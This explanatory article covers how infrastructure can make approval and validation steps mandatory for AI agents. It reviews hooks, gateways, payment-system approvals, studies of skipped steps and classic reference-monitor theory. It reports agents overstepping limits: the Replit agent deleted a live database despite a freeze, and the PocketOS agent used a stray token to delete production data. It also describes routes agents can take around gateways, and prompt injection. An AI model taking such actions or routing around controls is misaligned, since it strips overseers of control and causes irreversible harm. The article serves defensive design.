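# Enforcing Validation and Approval Steps for AI Agents Through Infrastructure

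## What does it mean for infrastructure to enforce a workflow step?

An AI agent is a large language model that pursues a task by operating other software. The model produces only text, but some of that text is a *tool call*, which contains the name of a function, such as `create_payment`, and the values it needs, such as an amount and an account number. A surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, defines a tool call broadly as any request from a model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute or transmit something, which includes both looking up an address and wiring money abroad.

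Each request to an outside system has to carry a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof that the caller may act. Some credentials are very powerful. For example, any person, agent or system with a Stripe account's secret key can create charges, issue refunds and trigger payouts, according to *Restricted API keys*, a page in the payment company's developer documentation.

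Organisations put *required steps* before actions like these. A *validation step* tests whether something is correct, as a test run or an identity check does. In an *approval step*, an authorised person or system consents to a specific action. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* similarly separates automatic checks on the arguments or results of a tool call from a pause for approval before side effects such as cancellations or shell commands. Infrastructure enforces a required step when nothing the agent does can make the later action succeed unless the step has taken place.

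### An invoice for $48,000

Take a company that lets an agent pay its suppliers. An invoice for $48,000 comes in, and the company's procedure runs as follows:

1. Check that the bank details on the invoice belong to the supplier.
2. Match the invoice to an order that the company placed.
3. Obtain a person's approval.
4. Pay.

The bank check and the order match are validation steps, and the person's consent is an approval step. All of them protect the payment.

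In older software, the person who approved an action often also had the power to carry it out. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change to a shared code base on GitHub, where the person who approved the change typically also held the login session that carried it out. With an agent, approval and the power to act can be separate, because the agent's process may hold the credential while a person reviews the work somewhere else. In the invoice case, the agent may send the money while the finance manager is still reading the invoice, because the agent's key already works.

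A company can tell an agent to get approval before paying. If nothing else prevents an unapproved payment, this is an *advisory rule*, because the agent can ignore it and the payment still goes out. A mandatory rule makes the payment fail until the approval exists. Stronger wording doesn't make a rule mandatory, so even an instruction in capital letters is advisory if nothing outside the model checks it. A mandatory rule needs a *gate*, a point outside the agent that blocks the action until someone or something shows that the required steps are done. The test is whether the payment fails when the agent skips those steps and calls the payment function directly.

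Logging does not pass this test. A company that records every tool call may discover on Friday that Tuesday's payment had no approval, and by then the recipient may have moved the money. GoCardless, another payment company, warns in *Approve an outbound payment* that nobody can cancel an instant outbound payment once it has started. Detecting a missing approval later works tolerably for actions that a company can reverse, such as an edit to a record. A log entry is also a poor basis for deciding what may happen next. As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, an entry recording that Alice approved does not identify which version of the work she approved, or under which policy.

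### Five places for one rule

The simplest place to put the rule is the prompt, the instructions that the model reads along with its task. But if the rule exists only there, an agent that skips approval and calls the payment function still pays $48,000. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), a guide to the company's coding agent, says the model follows a "never do this" instruction most of the time but can fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains planted instructions (an attack called prompt injection). *LLM-as-Code* (2026) attributes this weakness to the fact that a model samples each decision about what to do next from a probability distribution, which makes its compliance with a rule only probable. The paper concedes that a capable model will usually manage a three-step recipe. Training helps too, and Surapani and colleagues value it as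 a first filter that reduces the number of unauthorised calls a model proposes. But some unapproved payments can still go through, and even when the model holds back, there is no record that anyone checked a policy.

The rule can also be part of the agent's own code, the program that runs the model and executes its calls. Many such programs accept *hooks*, which Anthropic describes as commands that run at specific points in the program's lifecycle, so an action doesn't depend on the model choosing it. In Claude Code, a hook that runs before each tool call can inspect the call and deny it, for example when the agent calls the payment function.

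Hooks still have two weaknesses. The first is that a hook exists only where someone has installed it, and a user who controls the settings can remove it. Anthropic therefore directs companies to administrator-deployed settings that a user's local configuration cannot override. (Some hooks also leave the decision to a model, so the check always runs but its result depends on the model's judgement.) The second, larger weakness is that the agent may have another way to pay. If it has a terminal and can reach the payment key, it can send the same request to the payment company without using the payment tool. A hook can also inspect terminal commands, but it then has to recognise a payment in whatever form the agent writes it. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run the terminal with access to the user's own credentials.

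A more thorough arrangement is to have a program, rather than the model, control the order of the steps. This orchestrating program often runs on a workflow engine that keeps track of each case, and it calls the model only for the parts that need reading or judgement, such as finding the account number in a scanned invoice. *LLM-as-Code* argues for this design on the ground that ordinary code guarantees what a prompt can only request: a function returns before its caller resumes, and a branch runs only if its condition holds. However, some orchestrators are themselves agents, which leaves the order of the steps up to a model again. AWS's guidance, *AGENTSEC06-BP02 Implement workflow orchestration security controls*, covers both these orchestrator agents, which decide as they go which other agents to invoke, and state machines, which follow a sequence that developers defined in advance.

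Under a fixed program, the effect of a premature payment call depends on whether the system executes the call or treats it as a proposal. With AWS's return of control setting, the agent's function call goes back to the company's application, which can show it to a person, validate it, change its values or reject it. The agent's calls alone therefore move no money, but this holds only as long as the agent has no payment key of its own. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this condition *credential confinement*, meaning that only the component that checks the approval may hold the credential for the action. Their design assumes this condition, and they leave open whether any given agent system meets it.

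AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that a hard-coded workflow, on its own, defeats the purpose of using a language model to run the task, and that agents that need to adapt require something looser. This objection is weaker for invoices, where the steps are always the same, and the article accepts hard-coding for well-understood workflows.

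Its own proposal is a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks each call it receives with a *policy engine*, software that evaluates written rules and returns allow or deny. Once a company attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. For example, it refuses a call to the payment function unless a rule allows that call with those values. The rules are in one place, which makes them easier to audit than checks scattered through the code of many tools. But the gateway can only block calls that pass through it, so an agent with its own payment key and an open internet connection can bypass it.

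The gateway is also limited in how it can enforce "approve before paying", because AWS chose a rule language, Cedar, that excludes stateful operations so that identical requests always get identical decisions. Cedar can easily handle "refuse refunds above $500", but "refuse until the manager has approved" depends on an earlier event, so the policy engine must receive a record of the approval along with the request. The reliability of the check then depends on where that record comes from. In one of the article's sample rules, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. If a field reading `approved: true` also comes from the model's call, the gateway is only checking the agent's own claim, which may be false. *MENTOR* (2026), a paper on making tool-using agents follow written procedures, found that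 agents in its travel example often invented an urgent reason and then tried to book business class.

The remaining place to enforce a step is the payment system itself. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes an approval rule that applies by default to outbound payments from keys a company has tagged as belonging to an agent. The agent's call returns an `approval_required` error, and Stripe opens a request for a designated reviewer, who cannot be the requester. If the reviewer approves, Stripe completes the payment without another call from the agent. If nobody approves within 14 days, the request expires. The rule applies whether the agent's call came through a hook, a gateway or a bare terminal, because all these payments go through Stripe. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, recommends roughly the same approach, with authorisation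 handled by downstream systems rather than the model. OWASP (2026) has since moved excessive agency from sixth to third on the list.

An agent may still be able to bypass a rule that sits in the infrastructure. Mambu's *Payment approvals* says that a program can set `auto_approval=true` when it creates a payment order, and the order then counts as approved. An agent with that option can therefore skip the approval step. GoCardless is stricter and requires explicit approval for every outbound payment. But the approval is itself an API request, so an agent whose credential covers that request could approve its own payment. Stripe lets administrators edit or delete approval rules, including the default ones, although a company can require a second person's approval for rule changes too. An agent with an administrator's access would therefore be harder to constrain than one with a tagged key.

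A gate also enforces only the steps it covers. Stripe's rule requires a person to approve the $48,000, but it doesn't require anyone to check the bank details or find the order first. GoCardless also enforces an earlier step, opening the approval only after its verification checks on the payee are complete. Those checks can be complete without having passed, so the reviewer still has to read the results and decide.

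### Permission to pay, and permission to pay now

Ordinary access control, which every payment system already has, determines whether a caller may pay, but not whether the caller has completed the bank check first. Stripe's restricted keys, for example, let a company choose None, Read or Write for each type of resource. Stripe recommends them for agents because they limit the damage that a lost or stolen key can do. But an agent whose job ends in a payment needs a key that can make payments, and it has that permission from the moment the company issues the key, even before the bank check.

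Procedural permission, by contrast, concerns whether *this payment* may happen now, given what has been done so far. *MENTOR* describes it as obligations that an agent must fulfil before a later call is allowed, such as checking the distance of a trip before booking any travel. The two kinds of permission differ at almost every stage of processing the invoice.

| Situation when the agent calls the payment function | May this caller pay? | May this payment happen now? |
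|---|---|---|
| The invoice has just arrived | Yes | No |
| Bank details and order match, but nobody has approved | Yes | No |
| The manager approved $48,000, and the agent asks to pay $84,000 | Yes | No |
| Every step is done for exactly this payment | Yes | Yes |
| The payment went out, and the agent tries again after a timeout | Yes | No |

More detailed access control can narrow the gap. Role-based systems grant permissions by job, such as accounts clerk, and cannot distinguish between rows of the table. Attribute-based systems evaluate facts about the caller, the object and the circumstances, and "a manager has approved this payment" could be one of those facts. Surapani and colleagues observe that the decision is only as good as the facts behind it. If the surrounding system cannot supply them reliably, the rule either refuses too many requests or relies on values from the model it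 is meant to govern. They find the same gap in the access systems of the large cloud providers, which can restrict the tools an agent may call but do not assess a call based on earlier calls.

Procedural permission can also lapse. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes how a check at the start of a task goes out of date when a helper agent carries on after the main agent has changed its plan, or when a retry repeats an operation whose outcome is unknown. Retrying a supplier payment could mean paying $48,000 twice.

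So somebody has to keep a record, outside the agent, of which steps are done for each payment, and the gate has to check that record when it pays. The places compared above differ in how well they can do this. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in which moving a check from the resource towards the model gives it more of the task's context but less power to refuse. The agent's own program has the invoice, the order and the conversation, but a call can bypass it. The payment system can refuse any call, but it often receives little more than a valid key, an amount and an account number. Unless the company also sends it the results of the bank check and the order match, it cannot distinguish a properly checked invoice from one that the agent never opened.

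## Why do agents with valid credentials skip required steps?

When a key works before the bank check as well as after it, the check happens only if the agent performs it. The model may disregard the instruction to do so or lose track of it in a long task. A dishonest customer, or someone who has planted a document, may persuade the model that the check is unnecessary. Sometimes the written procedure is unclear or depends on a fact the agent cannot see. Better models could remove some of these causes, but the key would still work without the check.

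### Missing steps and misplaced steps

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) counted skipped steps across an unusually wide range of procedures. In its system, a language model reads part of a written manual and writes a task, along with automatic checks on the tool calls that an agent should and should not make. In one task, an employee wants a monitor that is in stock, so the checks fail any run in which the agent creates a purchase order.

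Because the language model may get these checks wrong, it also writes a separate formal description of the same rules. A logic solver then searches for sequences of calls that satisfy one version but break the other, and the system repairs whichever version seems to be at fault. The researchers dropped tasks whose two versions still conflicted after five rounds of repair and inspected the rest by hand.

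That left 285 tasks in six domains. Three are customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The other three are office purchasing and travel, aircraft cabin safety, and the doctor's job in the video game *Sneaky Sasquatch*, with a fan wiki as the manual. Six models attempted every task five times, and their runs failed 10,895 checks.

| What went wrong | Failed checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
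| The agent never made a required call | 6,349 | 58% |
| An ordering rule failed because a call it refers to never happened | 2,006 | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| The agent satisfied none of several permitted alternatives | 105 | 1% |

The second and fourth rows show that the problem is mostly omission. A rule such as "check the inventory before assigning a warehouse picker" can fail because the agent checks too late or never checks at all. Only 250 of the 2,256 failures of this kind involved calls made in the wrong order. The missing calls in the first two rows together account for more than 76% of all failures. A tool that only reordered an agent's calls would fix very little, because the call it needed to move would usually be missing.

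The missing calls were mostly lookups. In retail, agents failed 615 checks that required them to look up an item's details, and in office purchasing they failed 449 that required them to look up inventory. One retail task is to swap an item on an order that can no longer be changed. Qwen3.6, the strongest of the six models overall, made six lookups and left the order alone in all five attempts. Two smaller models looked up the order and then immediately tried to modify it, also in all five attempts.

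These are shares of failed checks, and one mistake can fail more than one check. A single omission, for example, can fail both a "must call" check and an ordering check. A call with the wrong values counts as a missing call. Forbidden calls are not always a sign of haste. In the three customer-service domains, the most common forbidden call was handing the customer to a human when the policy expected the agent to handle the request itself.

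### The right result without the check

Anand and colleagues took their customer-service domains from τ²-bench, a common test in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy. The test usually scores the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer, so an agent that cancels a reservation without looking at it loses no points if the policy happened to allow the cancellation.

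*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a *near miss* as a run that ends in the right result although the agent skipped a required check. In one example, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation made "this morning". The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should look up the booking time. If the agent believes the customer without checking, and the customer is honest, the final database still matches the benchmark's expected result.

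The method for finding near misses builds on ToolGuard, a system that converts a written policy into short programs that check proposed changes. For each change an agent made, the method reruns the matching program and notes which lookups it needs. It then searches the earlier part of the run for the same lookup or another that would have returned the same information. If it finds neither, the change counts as a near miss. The customer's own statements do not count as a lookup.

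Six models each ran 50 airline tasks four times. Among the runs in which an agent called a tool that changes records, between 8% and 17% were near misses. The step agents skipped most often was checking a flight's status before moving a customer onto it.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a paper on a system that tracks an agent's progress through a workflow, applied the same idea to individual changes. In successful runs by GPT 5.4 agents with no guard, 25.4% of the executed changes in airline runs and 47.6% in retail runs lacked at least one lookup that should have come first. These rates are shares of changes, so they are not directly comparable with the 8% to 17%, which are shares of runs.

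Both measures also depend on programs that a language model wrote. Rabinovich and colleagues first had GPT-5.1-Codex write the search program. That program flagged near misses in 17% of one agent's runs and 20% of another's, but a human annotator found them in only 7% of each agent's runs. They switched to a program written by Claude Sonnet 4, and its results matched the annotator's. The 25.4% and 47.6% are therefore best read as estimates, but even if the true retail rate were half the reported 47.6%, nearly a quarter of the changes would have gone ahead without a required lookup.

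A company that chooses its agent by final results will not see any of this. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) also warns that outcome-only benchmarks can miss unsafe tool use and broken prompt rules. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, notes that a passing score does not certify each call in the run. If developers also train models on final results alone, the training does not reward looking first. That explanation is plausible, but none of these papers tests it by comparing models trained with and without such a reward.

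### Instructions that sometimes fail

An agent may follow a prompt in one run and not in the next, so a single successful demonstration proves little. Kang and colleagues ran every task four times. Without a guard, the GPT 5.4 agent had an average success rate of 64% on airline tasks and succeeded all four times on 46% of them. On telecom tasks, the figures were 38% and 19%.

Chance is only part of the explanation. If each airline attempt had independently had a 64% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded four times in a row on only about 17% of tasks. The actual figure was much higher because the agent handled some tasks reliably and failed others repeatedly. These scores count every kind of failure, not just skipped steps, but they suggest that retrying is a poor remedy.

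A more detailed prompt may not help much either. Kang and colleagues put a complete workflow graph, with every step and branch, into the agent's instructions. On tasks where the agent had to make a permitted change, the share that succeeded four times did not rise in any domain, and in retail it fell from 56% to 31%. The graph did improve the agent's procedure on the telecom tasks, where 63 of 160 runs both succeeded and followed every step the researchers checked, compared with 28 of 160 without the graph. So written instructions affect what an agent does, but even with the graph, the agent failed the task or missed a step in most telecom runs.

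The evidence that agents follow instructions less reliably as a task goes on is more mixed. Telecom support involves long chains of steps in which the agent diagnoses a fault, tells the customer what to do and checks the result. Agents succeeded in all four attempts on 68% of these tasks when an outside checker recorded their place in the workflow, compared with 35% when the checker had only the policy text. The advantage was much smaller in airline and retail tasks, where most requirements can be met in any order. This is consistent with agents losing their place. But a long manual did not by itself make tasks harder in Anand and colleagues' tests. Models generally did worse on retail, which had a 1,158-word policy, than on cabin safety, which had a 16,644-word manual. The researchers attribute this to the more complicated tools in retail.

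Other failures start when someone makes a false or unverified claim to the agent. In a test called CRAFT, simulated airline customers lie about their eligibility to obtain changes that the policy forbids. Kang and colleagues found that these customers succeeded in 20% of trials against a GPT 5.4 agent without a guard. In a scenario described by Rabinovich and colleagues, a customer making a request to a clinic's booking assistant mentions being a Gold member, a status that affects the price. Nearly all the agents accepted this without looking it up. If the customer is honest, this is a near miss because the price is still correct, but a dishonest customer would get a discount. A fraudster could exploit the same behavior by sending an invoice which states that the supplier's new bank details "have already been verified".

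An agent can also break a rule because it cannot see a fact the rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines requests that look normal and come from a user authorized to use the tool. Whether the action is allowed depends on information the agent doesn't have, such as who a document's recipient is or where the document came from, so reading the prompt more carefully does not help.

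### Keys that work too early

These lapses matter mostly because the system behind the tool often doesn't refuse the action. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline policy in τ²-bench warns twice that the booking system does not check its own cancellation rules. Any agent with access to the cancellation function can therefore cancel even ineligible reservations. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests formally verified checks on tool calls, found 338 cases on the same benchmark in which agents changed a record without the customer's confirmation.

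An accident with a coding agent shows the same weakness outside a benchmark. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, an AI-assisted programming company, deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin wrote in public posts that he had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent's database access allowed it to delete live data, and no part of the system required Lemkin's approval first. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing separate development and production databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code.

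In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a production database belonging to PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working on a test environment when it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used a Railway token it found in an unrelated file. The token was created for managing web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. Railway's interface carried out the deletion after a single request, without requiring confirmation.

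The Replit agent used access it had for its work, and the missing safeguard was an approval enforced by the database or the platform. The PocketOS agent used access that no one meant it to have, through the kind of second route that bypasses a gateway.

*ActPlane* (2026) measured how easily such a second route goes undetected. It compared enforcement inside the operating system with three other methods, including a filter on the text of tool calls. The operating-system method detected 77% of violations overall, while the other three detected 34% to 40%. Those three detected almost none when the forbidden effect happened inside a subprocess or behind a command that looked harmless. The experiment does not show how often agents take such routes unprompted.

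### Unclear rules

Agents sometimes appear to skip a step because people disagree about what the rule requires. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) identifies 17 places in the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench where a competent person could justify more than one action. One clause lets the agent offer compensation for a delayed flight "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the reservation. Agents consistently treated the change or cancellation as a required step and withheld the compensation until it happened, but the benchmark's expected answer is to pay without it. On the two tasks that depend on this clause, three models succeeded in 1 of 24 runs. A stricter reader would think that an agent following the benchmark's reading had skipped a step.

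Another gap concerns basic economy tickets. The policy forbids changing their flights but allows cabin upgrades, and it does not specify whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. In one task, the benchmark's expected answer is to upgrade and then change the flight. When *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* put a gate in front of the airline tools, an agent on this task requested the flight change before the upgrade, and the gate blocked the request. This was correct under the policy, but it does not settle whether upgrading first would make the change legitimate. The maintainers of τ³-bench, the benchmark's next version, later revised two tasks that depend on this gap. Cao reports that they permitted the workaround in one and refused it in the other, without changing the policy.

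These gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. The three models succeeded in 37% of runs on those seven and 51% on the rest. The retail policy also has two gaps, but they affected none of the 114 retail tasks because the retail tools reject the actions that the policy leaves unclear. For example, the policy does not specify whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but the cancellation tool rejects modified orders because they no longer have the required status.

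Ambiguity therefore explains only part of the skipping. It does not affect the other 43 airline tasks, and in most near misses the agent skipped a simple lookup it could have made. Anand and colleagues also removed many disputed cases before counting, since the conflicts their system could not repair came mainly from ambiguous passages in the manuals.

### Would better models stop skipping steps?

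There is some evidence that this problem will fade as models improve. *LEANGUARD* tested five models without a guard, and a language model judge found policy violations in 14% to 15% of runs by the two smallest and in 5% to 8% of runs by the three larger ones. Models also differ in how often they act before looking anything up. In Anand and colleagues' airline and retail tasks, Qwen3.6 never changed a record before its first lookup, and they suggest that developers could teach this habit to other models. But the same model acted before looking anything up in 38% of attempts on cabin safety tasks and 20% on telecom tasks. All six models in Anand and colleagues' study were small or mid-sized, so the results cannot show how a frontier model would do.

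The near-miss results are less encouraging, because they give no sign that near misses disappear as models improve. GPT-5 had the highest rate of the six models that Rabinovich and colleagues tested, with 17 near misses in 98 runs that called a record-changing tool, while the open model GPT-oss-120b had 8 in 93. These numbers are too small to show that stronger models skip more steps. The researchers also found no clear relationship between a model's rate of open violations and its rate of near misses.

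Unclear rules can be more of a problem for more capable models. GPT-5 scored highest of Cao's three models on tasks with clear rules, at 65%, but fell to 32% on the ambiguous ones. The other two lost only about five points. GPT-5 also explored workarounds most often. Some of those workarounds were defensible, so the drop is partly a fault in the scoring. Still, a company that intends one reading of a rule will be surprised when an agent finds another.

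The main dispute is now over the telecom tasks in τ²-bench. The best score on the public leaderboard exceeds 98%, so some researchers consider these tasks solved and leave them out of their experiments. But Kang and colleagues' GPT 5.4 agent completed only 38% of them without guidance.

The set-ups differ in ways that affect the results. In telecom, the customer has to carry out many of the repairs, such as switching off airplane mode, so the result depends on both the agent and the model that plays the customer. Kang and colleagues used GPT 4.1, the benchmark's default, as the customer, as did *PolicyGuard* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* used a different simulated customer from the leaderboard's in its airline tests and warns that its scores are therefore not comparable with published ones. Results also depend on the choice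 of tasks. On a 40-task subset of the telecom domain, the same unguided agent succeeded in 49% of runs instead of 38%.

A weak simulated customer can't fully explain the gap, because the same GPT 5.4 model, with the same customer and tasks, reached 87% once an outside system told it which step came next. This guidance added about 11 model calls per task, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. A leaderboard entry with a better agent program could also get similar help in another way. Measuring how much each factor contributes to the gap would require an experiment that changes one factor at a time.

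An agent could score even 98% and still skip required steps, because the score measures final results. The POLICYGUIDE paper also uses a separate list of telecom checks, written by two of its authors, which includes whether the agent identified the customer, diagnosed the fault before trying to fix it and confirmed that the fix had worked. Of the unguided agent's 79 successful runs on the 40-task subset, only 28 passed every check that applied.

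## What must be true before a step cannot be skipped?

Counting skipped steps measures how often an agent fails, but an agent that skips none in a thousand runs could still skip one in the next. A guarantee has to hold for every sequence of calls an agent could make, including those nobody has tried. Computer security researchers faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they had to control programs whose behaviour they could not predict.

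### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Many of them could write and run their own programs, so the Air Force had to assume that some program would try to read secret files. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) noted that every team known to have attacked such systems as a test had broken in. He argued that a failed attack would have proved little, because the testers might have missed a flaw.

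Anderson recommended building systems around a *reference monitor*. When a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. He set three requirements: nobody can tamper with the monitor, it runs on every attempt, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed all three conditions. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, which mostly ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware did not check every access. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

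Anderson reasoned that any program the monitor exempts from its checks becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. Suppose the invoice company blocks unapproved payments from its agent but lets an old nightly program pay whatever is listed in a spreadsheet. If the agent can edit the spreadsheet, the nightly program needs the approval check too.

Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder named this principle *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If a gate stores a payment's approval for ten minutes, it could still release the money after the manager has withdrawn her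 approval.

Another of their principles, *separation of privilege*, is to prefer locks that need two keys. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. In the invoice case, the agent's credential is one key and the manager's approval is the other. If the agent can also reach the manager's login session, it holds both keys.

These principles do not by themselves require steps to happen in order. Anderson's monitor checks each request against a table of who may do what to which object, which is ordinary access control unless something updates the table after each step. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary does include an ordering rule, the *prescript*, which someone must follow before the system permits access. This gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

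### Rules from bookkeeping

David Clark and David Wilson addressed this problem in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about leaked secrets, and based their model on two old accounting practices.

The first is the *well-formed transaction*, in which users can change important data only through programs that keep it consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a payment that reduces the cash balance needs a matching entry in another account. Under Clark and Wilson's rules, the system also keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. The invoice agent could run a certified `pay_invoice` program, but it could not write "approved" directly into the database.

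Clark and Wilson also required any program that accepts raw input to turn it into valid data or reject it, whatever the input is. Everything a language model writes is raw input, so an account number that the agent copied from an invoice remains raw input until a certified program has checked it against the supplier's record.

The other practice is *separation of duty*, which divides an operation among different people. When a company buys something, one person can authorise the order, another record the delivery, another record the invoice and another authorise the payment. This helps keep the records consistent with events outside the computer, because nobody can make the company pay for imaginary goods unless colleagues collude.

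Clark and Wilson applied the same idea to software by barring a person who certifies a program from also running it. Likewise, a coding agent that writes the validation code in `pay_invoice` and can deploy it without review should not also pay invoices.

A paper form often enforces these rules, because it collects signatures as it moves from desk to desk and the cashier can see which are missing. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) proposed transaction control expressions, a software mechanism that closely resembles these manual controls. A computer can do the cashier's job only if it records each payment's progress.

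### The payment procedure as a state machine

A state machine can keep this record. It is always in one of a fixed set of states, and each event moves it to another state, leaves it in the same state, or is not permitted. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider used such machines, which he called *security automata*, to specify what a monitor should allow. His simplest example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The machine needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending.

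The invoice procedure needs five states.

| State of the invoice | Event the gate accepts | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The bank details pass the check | Bank checked |
| Bank checked | The order match passes | Matched |
| Matched | The manager approves | Approved |
| Approved | The agent pays | Paid |
| Paid | No further step | None |

Events outside the procedure, such as reading the invoice again, leave the state unchanged. So does a failed bank check.

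Formally, a security automaton has a set of states *Q*, a set of initial states *Q*₀, a set of input symbols *I* and a transition function δ: *Q* × *I* → 2^*Q*. The function takes a state and an event and returns the set of states that may follow. Here δ(Approved, pay) = {Paid}, while δ(Bank checked, pay) = ∅. The automaton rejects a run as soon as no possible state remains.

A run that follows the procedure produces the sequence of events, or *trace*, "bank check passes, order match passes, manager approves, pay". The invoice moves from Received to Bank checked, Matched, Approved and Paid, and the gate lets the payment through. An agent that skips the order match and approval produces the trace "bank check passes, pay". The first event moves the invoice to Bank checked, but that state has no transition for paying, so the gate blocks the payment. It also blocks a second payment once the invoice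 is Paid.

Schneider's monitor stops the whole program at a violation, whereas a payment gate would normally return an error and let the agent continue. He regards replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one as not materially different from stopping the program.

Now suppose the agent finds a second key that works directly at the bank.

| What happens | What reaches the gate | State in the gate's record |
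|---|---|---|
| The bank details pass the check | Bank check passes | Bank checked |
| The agent pays $48,000 with the second key | Nothing | Bank checked |
| The order match passes | Order match passes | Matched |
| The manager approves | Manager approves | Approved |
| The agent pays $48,000 through the gate | Pay | Paid |

The gate correctly allowed or blocked every event that reached it, and its record shows a compliant run. But the company has paid $96,000, half of it before anyone approved a payment. The automaton guarantees only that the trace it reads is compliant, so the company has to make sure that this trace includes every payment. It can either cancel the second key or move that route behind the same gate.

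### What a gate cannot promise

Schneider also worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program and stop it. Such a monitor has no access to the program's future or to what the program might have done instead. He proved that it can enforce only *safety properties*, rules that forbid some definite bad event. In symbols, a set of acceptable runs Γ is a safety property if, for every run σ,

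σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ

Here σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of the run, and τ is any continuation. In other words, every unacceptable run contains a point after which no continuation can make it acceptable. "Never pay before approval" has this form because an unapproved payment violates it immediately, whatever happens next. It is also a history-based access control policy, where permission depends on earlier actions, and Schneider's monitors can enforce such policies (Basin et al., 2012).

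"Every approved invoice is eventually paid" does not have this form. However long an approved invoice has gone unpaid, somebody might still pay it tomorrow, so the monitor can never declare a violation. The same problem affects one of Schneider's opening examples, a policy against runs in which a customer pays for a service that the seller does not provide, because the seller could always deliver later.

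A monitor could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "no payment before delivery". Schneider warns that a stricter rule may also forbid acceptable runs and, in the extreme case, all runs. For example, a gate that refuses all payments satisfies "never pay before approval", but it also blocks approved payments.

Stopping an agent cannot enforce a deadline. "Someone decides on every invoice within 14 days" is a safety property, because an invoice still undecided on day 15 definitely violates it. But stopping the agent on day 14 does not produce a decision, and the deadline still passes. Schneider acknowledges that some safety properties cannot be enforced by stopping execution.

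The surrounding system can enforce more rules if it can act as well as refuse. Researchers have since proved that monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules beyond safety properties. Stripe's approval feature, for example, completes an approved payment itself.

Monitoring a single run cannot enforce some requirements, because they depend on what would happen in other runs. Schneider's example is information flow. Whether one value reveals another depends on how the two would vary across other possible runs. Requiring that a manager really review an invoice raises a similar problem. A real review means partly that she would have refused a bad invoice, but a careful approval and a careless one can leave the same trace.

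### Checking before the first fault

Even when a rule is enforceable, a gate may check it too late. Kang and colleagues call this timing *intervention coverage* and prove a theorem about it in the paper on their workflow-tracking system, POLICYGUIDE. The theorem assumes an ideal verifier, which never misjudges an event and whose refusals always hold.

Let *L*(*G*) be the set of complete event sequences that comply with a workflow *G*. A partial sequence is valid if some continuation turns it into one of these, and *P*_G is the set of all valid partial sequences. A *first deviation* is a pair (τ, *e*) in which the history τ is still valid, the agent can perform event *e* next, and τ followed by *e* is no longer valid. *D*_G is the set of first deviations that can actually arise. For a schedule *S* that determines when the verifier runs, *C*_S(*G*) is the set of first deviations that the verifier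 gets to inspect before they take effect. The theorem is that the procedure stays valid in every run if and only if

*C*_S(*G*) = *D*_G

Every run begins with an empty history, which is valid. If the verifier checks every step where a run could first deviate from the procedure, it blocks each deviation and the history stays valid. If the schedule of checks misses one of those steps, some run can reach it, and the agent can deviate there unchecked.

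A gate that runs only on payments gives the full guarantee only if every possible first deviation from the procedure is a payment. Suppose an instant transfer costs $30, and the company requires the agent to disclose this fee before asking for approval. A compliant run is "disclose fee, ask, manager approves, pay". If the agent asks without disclosing the fee, it breaks the procedure at "ask", two events before the payment gate runs.

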